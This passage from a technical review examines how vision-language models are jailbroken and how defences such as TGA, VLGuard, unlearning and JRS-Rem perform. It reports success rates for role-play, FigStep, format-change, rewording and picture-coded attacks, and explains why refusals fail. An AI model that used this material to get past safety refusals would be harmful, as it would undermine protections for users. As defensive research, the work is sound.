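ECSO, the defence that replaces a picture with a caption, averaged 19% without retraining, only two points below TGA. A separate classifier trained to detect harmful pictures blocked 40%. TGA had a clearer advantage over LLaVA-1.5-7B on SIUO, a test in which a harmless picture and a harmless question combine into a harmful request. It answered 31% of these safely, compared with 22%.

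The method also tolerated some bad captions. In a smaller run on 100,000 training examples, the defence rate was 18.6% with intact captions and 17.0% after the researchers damaged or swapped a fifth of them.

TGA kept its ordinary visual abilities. It scored 71.7 on science questions with pictures, while a LLaVA-1.5 model that the researchers trained on Mistral with the same data scored 67.9. The two models were within 0.3 points of each other on tests of general image understanding and of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture. None of these tests measure how often a model refuses harmless pictures. TGA refused to describe the picture of the man with the beer and another of a hand holding a lit cigarette, and the main results count such refusals as successes.

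### The role-play and in-context results

An appendix gives defence success rates for role-play, in-context attacks and FigStep. The last column below is the simple average of the paper's results for plain harmful pictures across the seven kinds of content.

| Model | Role-play | In-context | FigStep | Plain pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.95 | 1.52 | 2.47 | 0.42 |
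| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 4.55 | 2.48 | 2.91 | 4.55 |
| Unlearn-FigS | 13.48 | 9.45 | 10.57 | 13.48 |
| TGA | 21.08 | 15.43 | 17.44 | 21.19 |

TGA has the best figure in every column, but 79% of the role-play attacks, 85% of the in-context attacks and 83% of the FigStep attacks still succeeded against it. The paper does not describe the characters or the requests, give the number of demonstrations, or specify whether the characters and demonstrations were typed or shown in pictures. The last omission matters most because TGA works on pictures.

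The role-play column has a more serious problem. Its seven figures also appear in another of the paper's tables, as the models' overall defence rates in the comparison with the harmful-picture classifier. Four of them match the plain-picture averages to two decimal places. InstructBLIP's figure, 2.95, is the sum of its seven plain-picture rates, perhaps because the sum was not divided by seven to get the average. The column therefore probably repeats the plain-picture results and should not count as evidence that TGA resists role-play.

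If the plain-picture and in-context tests used the same kinds of request, the in-context attack reduced TGA's defence rate by 27%, from 21.19% to 15.43%, and Unlearn-FigS's by 30%. TGA started with a higher rate and lost almost the same proportion of it. This looks more like a higher initial refusal rate than better resistance to demonstrations.

The method also gives reason to expect this, since nothing in the training loss trains the model to resist role-play or in-context examples. If TGA makes the model respond to demonstrations in images as it would to typed ones, it should resist them about as well as Mistral resists typed demonstrations, and enough of those can overcome a text model's refusals. A useful test would give the same attacks to Mistral as text and to TGA and an ordinary LLaVA model as images. It would also report how often each model complies with the same requests without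 the attack.

### Moving the projector's output towards text

A method called ReGap narrows the gap more simply. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) first measured how far apart image and text vectors were in several open models. Models with a larger gap tended to give more harmful answers (correlation 0.71). The researchers call this strong, but they compared only about five models, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with so few.

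ReGap adds a penalty while the projector is learning from captions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \big\| f_a^{v} - f_b^{t} \big\|_2^2$$

The penalty is the average squared distance between each of the $m$ image vectors, $f_a^v$, and each of the $n$ text vectors, $f_b^t$, at the language model's input. On its own, it would be smallest if every image vector equaled the average of the caption's text vectors. That would erase the differences between parts of the picture, but the ordinary captioning loss works against this.

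On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ReGap lowered the average rate of harmful answers across seven test sets from 50.4% to 44.8%. The text model alone had a rate of 12.4% on the requests without pictures. LLaVA's rate fell most for harmful requests with related photographs, from 68.3% to 52.0%. For FigStep, it fell only from 59.0% to 58.8%. ReGap did more for another model, ShareGPT4V, lowering its FigStep rate from 46.9% to 35.1%. Average scores on ordinary visual tasks fell by about one point on LLaVA.

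Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty deeper in the language model. For generated harmful pictures, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers was 68.1% without a defence and 63.2% with the penalty at the input, but 70.6% with the penalty on the first three layers and 69.7% with it on the last layer. Matching the deeper layers clearly does not always help. This finding is in tension with TGA, which matches pictures to captions at every layer, but the two results do not strictly contradict each other, because ReGap was training only the projector at that stage and compared individual tokens, whereas TGA also trained the language model and compared averages.

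The same study tested noise-resistant encoders on readable pictures, which the original encoder studies had barely done. On FigStep, LLaVA's rate of harmful answers fell from 59.0% to 54.8% with Robust CLIP and to 56.8% with Sim-CLIP. Combining either encoder with ReGap lowered it to about 44%. The test sets included no role-play or in-context attacks.

### Training on examples of refused pictures

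Developers can also train the model directly on which pictures and questions to refuse, without relying on transfer. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* introduced VLGuard, a dataset for this purpose. Its training set has 2,000 pictures, 977 of them harmful, and about 3,000 questions and answers generated by GPT-4. Each harmless picture comes with both a harmless and a harmful question, so a model cannot learn from the picture alone whether to refuse.

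The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on this set and 5,000 ordinary examples, which took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. The table gives the percentage of requests that the model answered.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 90.4 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard, harmful pictures | 72.6 | 0.2 |
| VLGuard, harmful questions about harmless pictures | 87.5 | 0.9 |
| Harmless typed questions that sound harmful | 91.2 | 80.8 |

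The last row shows some over-refusal. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, the model would answer only 41.6% of the harmless questions. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated the fine-tuning independently and found that LLaVA-1.5 stayed helpful but InternVL2-8B became overdefensive and noticeably less helpful.

Xu and colleagues left VLGuard out of their comparison because it uses harmful pictures in training and TGA does not. That is reasonable for testing whether refusals can transfer from text. But FigStep attacks succeeded 83% of the time against TGA and never against this VLGuard-trained version of LLaVA. Even allowing for different judges, that difference is large enough to matter to a developer choosing a defence.

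The VLGuard paper did not separately test role-play or in-context attacks. Its closest test used Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which another language model keeps rewriting a typed request until the target answers. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests before the fine-tuning and 34% after, or 20% when the safety data was mixed into LLaVA's main training set.

They also found harmful material in LLaVA's training data, including role-play jailbreaks. Llama Guard flagged 247 samples as unsafe. Removing these samples and retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered the share of unsafe typed questions it answered by only four percentage points, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that filtered data does not preserve refusals.

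Rewording harmful questions can undo much of the effect of safety training on VLGuard. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80% of the harmless questions in the training data began with the same common question word, so they reworded harmful questions to begin with it too. The fine-tuned LLaVA had refused almost all the original questions, but a single rewording of each succeeded 29% of the time. The success rate passed 50% with three attempts and approached 90% with more. Other paraphrases did not work, which suggests the model had partly learned to treat an opening word as a sign of safety. A role-play prompt changes far more of the wording, so a perfect score on FigStep is weak evidence that a model will resist role-play characters.

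Chen and colleagues recommend machine unlearning, which reduces a model's ability to produce harmful answers instead of teaching it when to refuse. They report that it cut attack success by up to 60% and unnecessary refusals by more than 84%.

### Whether text alone is enough

Chakraborty and colleagues had already applied unlearning to vision-language models, using only text. They reasoned that a harmful picture has to pass through the language model before it can produce a harmful answer. Making that model less willing to write such answers should therefore work for any kind of input. Their training reduces a combined loss, written here in simplified notation:

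$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{normal}}$$

$\ell_{\text{harm}}$ is low when a harmful answer is likely, so the minus sign means that training makes harmful answers less likely. $\ell_{\text{refuse}}$ is low when the model is likely to refuse a harmful request, and $\ell_{\text{normal}}$ is low when its answers to harmless questions stay close to the original model's. The researchers trained small additions to the language model's weights and left the encoder and projector unchanged.

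The table shows attack success rates in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Jailbreak in Pieces uses pictures of harmful objects with typed instructions that refer to them. Llama Guard judged the first two test sets, and three volunteers judged a small sample for FigStep.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV-28K sample | FigStep | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | 53.8 | – |
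| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, FigStep pictures | 28.5 | 21.0 | 4.6 | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep pictures | 61.1 | 38.2 | 30.8 | 13.7 |
| Fine-tuning, JailBreakV-28K | 7.9 | 6.8 | 16.5 | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning was the most effective method on the first two test sets and took about a sixth of the training time. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%, but an automatic rating of answer quality on harmless text questions fell from 0.49 to 0.31. The researchers did not test harmless questions that sound harmful.

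Xu and colleagues compared TGA with Unlearn-FigS, which they describe as textual unlearning. But Unlearn-FigS is the version trained on FigStep pictures, which was much weaker on the two test sets it had not trained on. They did not compare TGA with the text-only version. They also report, puzzlingly, that Unlearn-FigS defended against only 10.57% of FigStep attacks, although it had trained on those pictures. The volunteers found that attacks on the LLaVA-1.5 version succeeded only 4.6% of the time, a defence rate of about 95%. Xu and colleagues used a different language model and an automatic judge, but such a large difference is another reason to treat their jailbreak figures with caution.

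Some evidence also counts against the claim that text alone is enough. After the VLGuard researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on an existing set of text-only refusals, the model refused every plain harmful request in AdvBench. But FigStep attacks still succeeded 87% of the time, down from 90%, and the model answered 57% of the harmful pictures, down from 73%.

The training method may explain the disagreement. Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse the kinds of request in its training set, but the model may not recognise the same request in a picture. Unlearning also makes the harmful answer less likely, whatever form the request takes. Chakraborty and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and their table supports it, since unlearning was much more effective than fine-tuning on the same FigStep pictures. But the text-only experiments used different datasets, which could explain some of the difference.

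The JailBreakV-28K result is the most relevant to role-play, because most of that benchmark's attacks are typed jailbreaks, probably including many personas. If the sample has a similar mix, text-only unlearning stopped nearly all of the typed jailbreaks without changing the encoder or projector. Chakraborty and colleagues report only the combined rate, not a separate score for persona prompts that would show whether the method works against role-play.

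## Harm recognised but not refused, 2025 to 2026

A model may answer a harmful request typed in plain words when the user merely adds a picture. This cannot be explained by the assumption Xu and colleagues made when they trained a model to give pictures hidden states like those of their captions, which was that harmful pictures get past refusals because the layers where refusal begins do not detect the harm. Later studies measured what changes inside the model when a user adds a picture to a harmful text request.

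### The same question in a different format

Developers train a chat model on conversations in a fixed format, with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's and a set place for the image tokens. Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, tested whether refusals depend on that format. They kept the wording of the question the same and changed the role the model was to speak in, the position of the image tokens, or both. They call these changes role-modality attacks, though the attacks involve no role-play.

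Someone chatting with a hosted model usually cannot make these changes because the service adds the format itself, so the attacks matter mainly for open models and for what they show about safety training. Shayegani and colleagues published the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 520 AdvBench requests, with Llama Guard as the judge.

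| Format | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no picture | 0.8 | 26.7 | 5.8 |
| Role changed, no picture | 7.5 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| Standard, with picture | 6.2 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Role changed, with picture | 26.0 | 69.2 | 55.6 |
| Picture moved | 7.7 | 85.0 | 3.7 |
| Picture moved and role changed | 30.0 | 46.7 | 61.9 |

Phi was sensitive to the change of role, LLaVA to both changes, and Qwen mostly to the two combined. Putting the image in another position raised Qwen's rate to 32% and Phi's to 51% with the role unchanged. Replacing the picture of firearms with one of flowers changed the average rates for Qwen and Phi by no more than one percentage point and lowered LLaVA's by about seven, so the format mattered more than what the picture showed.

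The paper describes the combined changes as consistently stronger, but this depends on how success is judged. When the researchers counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, changing the role as well as moving the picture raised the attack success rate on LLaVA from 88% to 93%. The rate fell from 85% to 47% when Llama Guard judged the answers. Many answers to the combined attack were apparently neither refusals nor harmful, perhaps because the model was writing what a user might say next.

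### What the refusal direction can measure

To see how the altered format affected the model internally, Shayegani and colleagues computed a refusal direction, a direction in hidden-state space along which refused and answered requests differ. They took the last token's hidden state for 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, averaged each group, and subtracted:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad c = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot (-\mathbf{r})}{\|\mathbf{r}\|^2}$$

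Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the average change in hidden state that an attack causes among the requests where it succeeds. The coefficient $c$ measures how far the attack moves those requests towards the harmless average, where 1 is the full distance between the two averages.

All the attacks moved requests in roughly this direction. On Qwen2-VL, $c$ came close to 1 around layer 16 when the researchers both moved the picture and changed the role, and it was smaller when they made only one of these changes. They conclude that the altered format makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless, which is close to the older diagnosis.

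The measurement fits a second interpretation equally well. In the standard format, Qwen2-VL refused almost all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the two averages differ both in how harmful the requests are and in whether the model is about to refuse. A request may move towards the harmless average because the model no longer recognises it as harmful, or because the model still recognises the harm but is no longer about to refuse. Telling these apart requires comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers.

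### Training a model to ignore the format

Whichever reading is right, the researchers reduced the effect by training on about 8,000 requests, roughly half of them harmful, in eight combinations of role and image position. The training rewarded refusals of the harmful requests and normal answers to the harmless ones, whatever the format. It changed small additions to the language model and left the encoder and projector unchanged.

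After training, the average attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 21% to 0% for Qwen, from 75% to 3% for LLaVA, and from 47% to 2% for Phi. The averages cover both judging methods and every format except the standard one without a picture. On HarmBench, the rates after training were 0% for Qwen, 6% for LLaVA and 5% for Phi.

Afterwards, the models refused between 2% and 11% of everyday instructions, depending on the model and format, no worse overall than before. These instructions were not chosen to sound harmful, so they did not test whether the models had become too cautious about borderline questions. Accuracy on questions about photographs stayed level for Qwen and rose for Phi, but fell by almost five points for LLaVA.

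The training teaches the model that format should not affect refusals, but it contains no role-play characters and no examples of compliance.

### Harmful requests that fall into two groups

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, added pictures to requests whose typed wording was openly harmful, then compared the requests the model refused with those it answered harmfully. The refusal direction is not based on this comparison.

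They argue that to test harm carried by a picture, earlier studies both added the picture and removed the harmful words from the text, so the new wording could have caused the jailbreak. Fraud and breaches of privacy are also much harder to depict than a bomb, which a model may recognise in a photograph. Leaving the harmful words in the text makes any effect of adding the picture easier to isolate. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank picture raised the success rate on HADES requests by about 28 percentage points.

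The researchers recorded the last token's hidden state for 7,290 harmful inputs and 3,000 harmless ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 19 of LLaVA, the first direction separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, and the second separated refused inputs from jailbroken ones. Simple classifiers could tell harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs apart almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. The results were similar for ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

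The jailbroken inputs formed a group of their own, separate from the harmless ones. If the picture had simply made harmful requests look harmless, the two should have been mixed together. Wei, Li and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse, which they call the "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse" hypothesis.

Harm may not fully explain the separation between the hidden states for harmful and harmless inputs. The harmless inputs came from a general collection of questions about photographs and the harmful ones from safety tests, so the hidden states could differ because the two sources differ in style or subject. Even if the hidden states do encode harm, a classifier's ability to detect it does not prove that the model uses that information.

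The researchers also found that many harmful answers contained safety warnings, which they take as a sign that the model had recognised the danger. In one clear example, LLaVA gives instructions and then adds that the activity is illegal. However, the keywords they used to count warnings include "please note that" and "it is important to note", which also appear in many answers about harmless subjects, so the totals probably include some answers with no real warning.

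### Measuring the picture's push towards an answer

To calculate how much a picture contributes to a jailbreak, Wei, Li and colleagues first define a jailbreak direction. At each layer $\ell$, it points from the average hidden state of refused requests to the average of jailbroken ones:

$$\mathbf{d}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{jail}}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}}{\big\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{jail}}^{(\ell)} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ref}}^{(\ell)}\big\|_2}$$

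Both averages come from harmful requests, so $\mathbf{d}$ is less likely than $\mathbf{r}$ to mix harm with refusal. Dividing by the length makes $\mathbf{d}$ one unit long.

The model then processes the same text $T$ with the picture $I$ and without it. The difference between the two hidden states is the shift that the picture causes, and its projection on the jailbreak direction is the "jailbreak-related shift", $s$:

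$$\Delta\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(I, T) - \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(\varnothing, T), \qquad s^{(\ell)} = \Delta\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)} \cdot \mathbf{d}^{(\ell)}$$

Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers. Refused requests average (1, 2) and jailbroken ones average (5, 5). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $\mathbf{d}$ is (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request without a picture has the state (1, 2), and adding a picture moves it to (2, 9). The picture's shift is therefore (1, 7), and

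$$s = (1 \times 0.8) + (7 \times 0.6) = 5$$

The shift has two parts. The part along the jailbreak direction is 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), and the remaining (−3, 4) is at right angles to it. The defence, called JRS-Rem, subtracts the first part and keeps the second:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}(I, T) - s^{(\ell)}\mathbf{d}^{(\ell)} \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{s^{(\ell)}}{\|\Delta\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}\|_2} > 0.2$$

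| Hidden state | Coordinates | Position along the jailbreak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average refused request | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Average jailbroken request | (5, 5) | 7 |
| This request without the picture | (1, 2) | 2 |
| This request with the picture | (2, 9) | 7 |
| After JRS-Rem | (−2, 6) | 2 |

The threshold is there to keep JRS-Rem from altering the model's state on ordinary inputs. If a harmless picture caused a shift of (−2, 4), the projection would be 0.8 and the shift's length about 4.5. The ratio would be 0.18, so JRS-Rem would not change the state. In the researchers' tests, the ratio was usually above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

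The correction applies only to the last token before the model starts its answer. It requires no retraining, but it does require access to the model's hidden states and some extra processing of the prompt.

### Results of removing the shift

Wei, Li and colleagues calculated one set of directions for each model from 50 refused and 50 jailbroken HADES inputs, and used that set for every attack. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after the correction. When the request was typed, the pictures combined a generated image with harmful keywords.

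| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B | InternVL-Chat-19B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request typed, HADES | 84.9 → 12.4 | 71.7 → 2.1 | 31.7 → 6.1 |
| Harmful request typed, MM-SafetyBench | 81.4 → 11.7 | 73.1 → 5.1 | 73.1 → 5.7 |
| Harmful request typed, RedTeam-2K | 49.8 → 21.9 | 39.2 → 9.1 | 43.6 → 9.6 |
| Harm only in the picture, HADES | 67.0 → 35.3 | 66.8 → 9.2 | 67.7 → 3.6 |
| Harm only in the picture, MM-SafetyBench | 67.2 → 19.1 | 62.3 → 12.9 | 47.7 → 12.6 |
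| Picture with optimised pixels | 76.1 → 11.3 | 58.2 → 2.6 | 31.4 → 7.6 |
| Shuffled text and picture | 85.2 → 14.9 | 79.4 → 8.3 | 68.9 → 9.3 |

An attack counted as successful if at least two of three judges marked the answer as harmful. The judges were a search for refusal phrases and two safety classifiers.

Two interventions provide better evidence than the separation of the groups that movement along the jailbreak direction can cause a model to answer or refuse. On LLaVA, removing an equally large component in a random direction left attack success on HADES at 84%, so the correction does not work merely by disturbing the model. Pushing refused requests along the jailbreak direction turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, depending on the strength of the push, while the same push in a random direction converted fewer than 2%. These interventions do not test whether the model recognises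 harm, because they change only the direction that separates refusals from harmful answers.

The direction was not specific to HADES. Directions calculated from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam-2K gave success rates within two percentage points of those in the LLaVA column for typed requests. The researchers also tried an attack that optimised part of the picture to avoid triggering the defence. It succeeded on at most 14 of 100 examples, compared with 12 for an attack not designed to evade it. The evasive attack changed only pixels, so the result does not show what an attacker could achieve by rewriting the text.

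JRS-Rem barely affected ordinary performance. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, fell from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two other tests did not change. None of the three tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

The large reductions come from older models. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of the HADES requests with pictures before the correction and 0.9% after it, while its score on science questions fell by 1.5 points. The mechanism may still exist in newer models, but plain harmful requests with a picture are no longer a demanding test of it.

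The study did not include role-play or in-context attacks.

### Other ways to use hidden states

The same experiments compared JRS-Rem with defences based on other diagnoses. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on typed HADES requests with pictures.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.9% | 32.1 |
| CMRM | Subtracts the shift caused by a blank picture | 74.5% | 15.3 |
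| ShiftDC | Removes the picture's shift along a harmful–harmless direction | 72.9% | 30.0 |
| ECSO | Replaces the picture with a caption | 31.6% | 30.1 |
| AdaShield | Adds written safety instructions | 29.0% | 27.3 |
| JRS-Rem | Removes the shift along the jailbreak direction | 12.4% | 31.6 |

ShiftDC provides the most direct comparison because it is based on the assumption that pictures make harmful requests look harmless to the model. If that is right, correcting the shift should restore refusals. The correction helped only a little on LLaVA, but on ShareGPT4V it cut the attack success rate from 72% to 27%. These results support the newer diagnosis, that models recognise harm but fail to refuse, more strongly on LLaVA than on ShareGPT4V. They also come from the team that proposed the newer method.

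An earlier defence, ASTRA, derives its direction from perturbation attacks. In *Steering Away from Harm*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) hid parts of each perturbed image to find the image tokens that contributed most to the jailbreak. They then masked those tokens and used the average change in hidden state as the harmful direction. While the model generates its answer, ASTRA subtracts some of that direction if the current hidden state leans towards it. Against perturbations of up to 16/255, this reduced attack success from 45% to 9% on MiniGPT-4 and from 67% to 6% on Qwen2-VL.

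The researchers also tried a direction derived from typed jailbreak templates. On Qwen2-VL it had no effect on the noisy pictures, and attacks still succeeded 68% of the time. On MiniGPT-4 it reduced the success rate from 45% to 34%. A direction learned from one kind of attack therefore may not work on another. Wang, Wang and Zhang report that ASTRA itself transfers to some text-only attacks, but they tested it mainly on noise. Finding out whether it resists role-play would require a separate test with characters.

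Hidden states can also be used to block a request instead of correcting the model. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) trained detectors that compare a new input with known harmful and harmless ones before the model starts to answer. They chose the layers using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with almost identical wording, which avoids some of the style differences that complicate Wei, Li and colleagues' groups. The middle layers separated the pairs best.

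On LLaVA-1.6, one of the detectors caught 94% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless inputs. HiddenDetect, an existing detector, caught 80% and wrongly flagged 17%. The test included a family of attacks that the new detectors had not seen in training. Classifiers that used a separate model's representations of the same inputs did far worse, so the language model's own hidden states seem to contain useful information about harm. But a false alarm rate of 10% would annoy many users, and on Qwen2.5-VL the false alarm rates were about 18% to 25%.

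The detectors missed attacks spread over several turns of conversation until the researchers added five to ten examples of such attacks to the training data. This result is relevant to demonstrations, which also look like a conversation, but it does not measure how well the detectors would handle demonstrations.

### Harm that only the picture conveys

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give evidence that harm in a picture can be harder for a model to handle than harm in text, even if the model recognises harm when it fails to refuse. They tested six leading models of the time on HarmBench requests whose harmful content the model had to infer from either a picture or an equivalent text.

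The best-known result is that coded requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded more often as pictures than as text. With five attempts per request, the picture version worked at least once for 40.9% of requests and the text version for 10.7%. With one attempt, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%.

The other comparisons are mixed. Each cell below gives the percentage success rate with five attempts, first for the text version and then for the picture version. Hidden objects and hidden words were both compared with the same text version.

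| Model | Coded request | Hidden object | Hidden word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |
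| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | – / 6.3 |

The picture version had the higher rate in 11 of the 23 complete comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much weaker against hidden objects and words in pictures, but it resisted coded requests about equally well in either form. The riddles always worked better as text. Azulay and colleagues think this is partly because the models often could not solve the visual riddles. Some apparent resistance may therefore disappear as models get better at reading pictures.

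Three language models judged each answer, and an attack succeeded only if the answer gave clear, useful information. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also models under attack, but all three judges agreed on 84% of answers.

These results show that refusals learned from text do not reliably carry over to harm that a model infers from a picture. They do not show that pictures are generally more dangerous than text, or that the model failed to recognise the harm. A model that gives useful instructions for a request hidden in a picture must have identified at least what the request was about.

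A small experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B supports this distinction. Azulay and colleagues replaced harmful objects in pictures and then read the most likely words from the model's intermediate layers. Words for the original objects remained likely in the layers that represent meaning, but the refusal signal in later layers was much weaker than for the unaltered pictures. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, but suggest that the model may work out the harmful meaning too late to trigger a refusal.

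### Whether the diagnoses conflict

The disagreement narrows once "recognising harm" is split into steps. A model has to obtain the harmful meaning from the input, represent it in a form the refusal mechanism can use, and then refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues used typed requests, where the text model can usually manage the first two steps without the picture. In that setting, the picture mainly interferes with the last step. When only the picture contains the harm, any of the three steps can fail.

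Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, place the failure at the second step. They compared image tokens with the vectors of unsafe words such as "violence". In Qwen2-VL, the image tokens were less similar to those words when an attack succeeded than when the model refused. They conclude that the picture's harmful content is too weak by the time it reaches the language model. Their defence finds the image tokens most similar to the unsafe words and adds some of those words' vectors to them.

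This account of harm carried only by a picture is plausible, but the evidence for the defence is weak. For DeepSeek-VL-7B, the published attack success rates are about 30% of the undefended rate with ShiftDC and 15.3% with the new defence, and these fractions are almost exactly the same for every kind of request and picture. Separate tests would be very unlikely to produce such regular results. One category also appears to contain only 44 requests. If so, some of its reported percentages don't correspond to any whole number of answered requests.

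JRS-Rem is a better test of whether the two kinds of input have something in common. Its direction came from typed harmful requests, but it also reduced attacks with harm only in the picture, so at least part of the failure seems to be shared. On LLaVA, however, 35% of the picture-only HADES attacks still succeeded, compared with 12% of the typed ones. The extra successes could be cases where the model never represented the harm clearly enough to refuse. InternVL showed no such difference on HADES, so the balance between the two failures varies by model.

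This evidence favours the newer diagnosis for openly harmful text with a picture attached. Neither diagnosis is sufficient when only the picture conveys the harm. Making the picture's meaning clearer may help the model detect the harm, but it will not help if the model already detects it and answers anyway.

### Where role-play and demonstrations fit

A role-play character described in typed text usually comes with a plain harmful request, so the problem is more likely a failure to refuse than a failure to understand. Shayegani and colleagues tested several typed jailbreaks without images on their three vision-language models. The table gives success rates in per cent, as judged by Llama Guard, with the standard chat format and no adversarial training.

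| Typed attack | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Phi-3.5-vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM character | 53.5 | 96.2 | 59.6 |
| "Evil confidant" character | 19.0 | 93.3 | 16.5 |
| Few-shot examples | 81.0 | 96.2 | 96.5 |

The few-shot figure for Qwen is uncertain because a search for refusal phrases counted less than 1% of its answers as successes. Even so, both role-play characters and in-context examples clearly can jailbreak these models without relying on the image pathway.

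JRS-Rem would do nothing against the attacks in this table. Without a picture, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is zero and there is no shift to remove, a limit that Wei, Li and colleagues acknowledge. Attaching a blank picture would not change much. At any one layer, the correction returns the hidden state to the position along the jailbreak direction that it would have had with text alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} \cdot \mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h}(I,T) \cdot \mathbf{d} - s = \mathbf{h}(\varnothing,T) \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

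JRS-Rem can remove only the shift that the picture adds. In the numerical example, it returns the request to position 2, where the model refuses. If a role-play character in the typed prompt had already moved the request to position 7, JRS-Rem would return it to 7, and the model would probably answer.

In Visual-RolePlay, the picture supplies both the character and the request, so the defence has more to act on. JRS-Rem might remove the resulting push towards answering while keeping the information that the request is harmful. This is worth testing because JRS-Rem succeeded against harm carried only by pictures. But the character also gives the model a reason to comply, and the jailbreak direction came from requests without a character. Ma and colleagues found that a written reminder to check for harmful content did little against Visual-RolePlay, which suggests that noticing the harm is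 not the main difficulty there either.

Demonstrations partly fit the newer diagnosis, because typed examples of harmful requests and answers leave little doubt about the subject. But the failure has a different cause, because the examples set a pattern of compliance. JRS-Rem uses the text-only state as its reference point, and each typed example may move that state further towards compliance. If so, JRS-Rem would protect less as the attacker adds examples, even if it always removed the picture's whole contribution.

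Researchers could test these predictions by recording hidden states for the same harmful request alone, with a role-play character described in text, and with increasing numbers of text demonstrations, each with and without a picture. If the hidden state still encodes harm but moves towards the jailbroken group even without a picture, the fix has to change how the language model responds to the text.

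## Similarity to human vision and to language as a source of resistance, 2026

A model that represents pictures more accurately might be harder to persuade of false claims about them. One 2026 study compared image encoders with the human brain, then tested whether the models could be persuaded to accept false claims about pictures. Another 2026 study examined how closely the vectors for pictures can match those for text. Neither measured jailbreaks, but both are relevant to defences that change how a model represents images.

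### Comparing an image encoder with the brain

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, tested 12 open vision-language models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters. (Lead author Arya Shah is not the Shah whose team had GPT-4 invent characters in 2023.) The 2026 study used recordings from eight people who had looked at thousands of everyday photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. The recordings give the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, to each photograph.

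The researchers gave the same photographs to each model's image encoder and averaged the output into one vector per photograph. They then looked for weights that predict the brain responses from these vectors:

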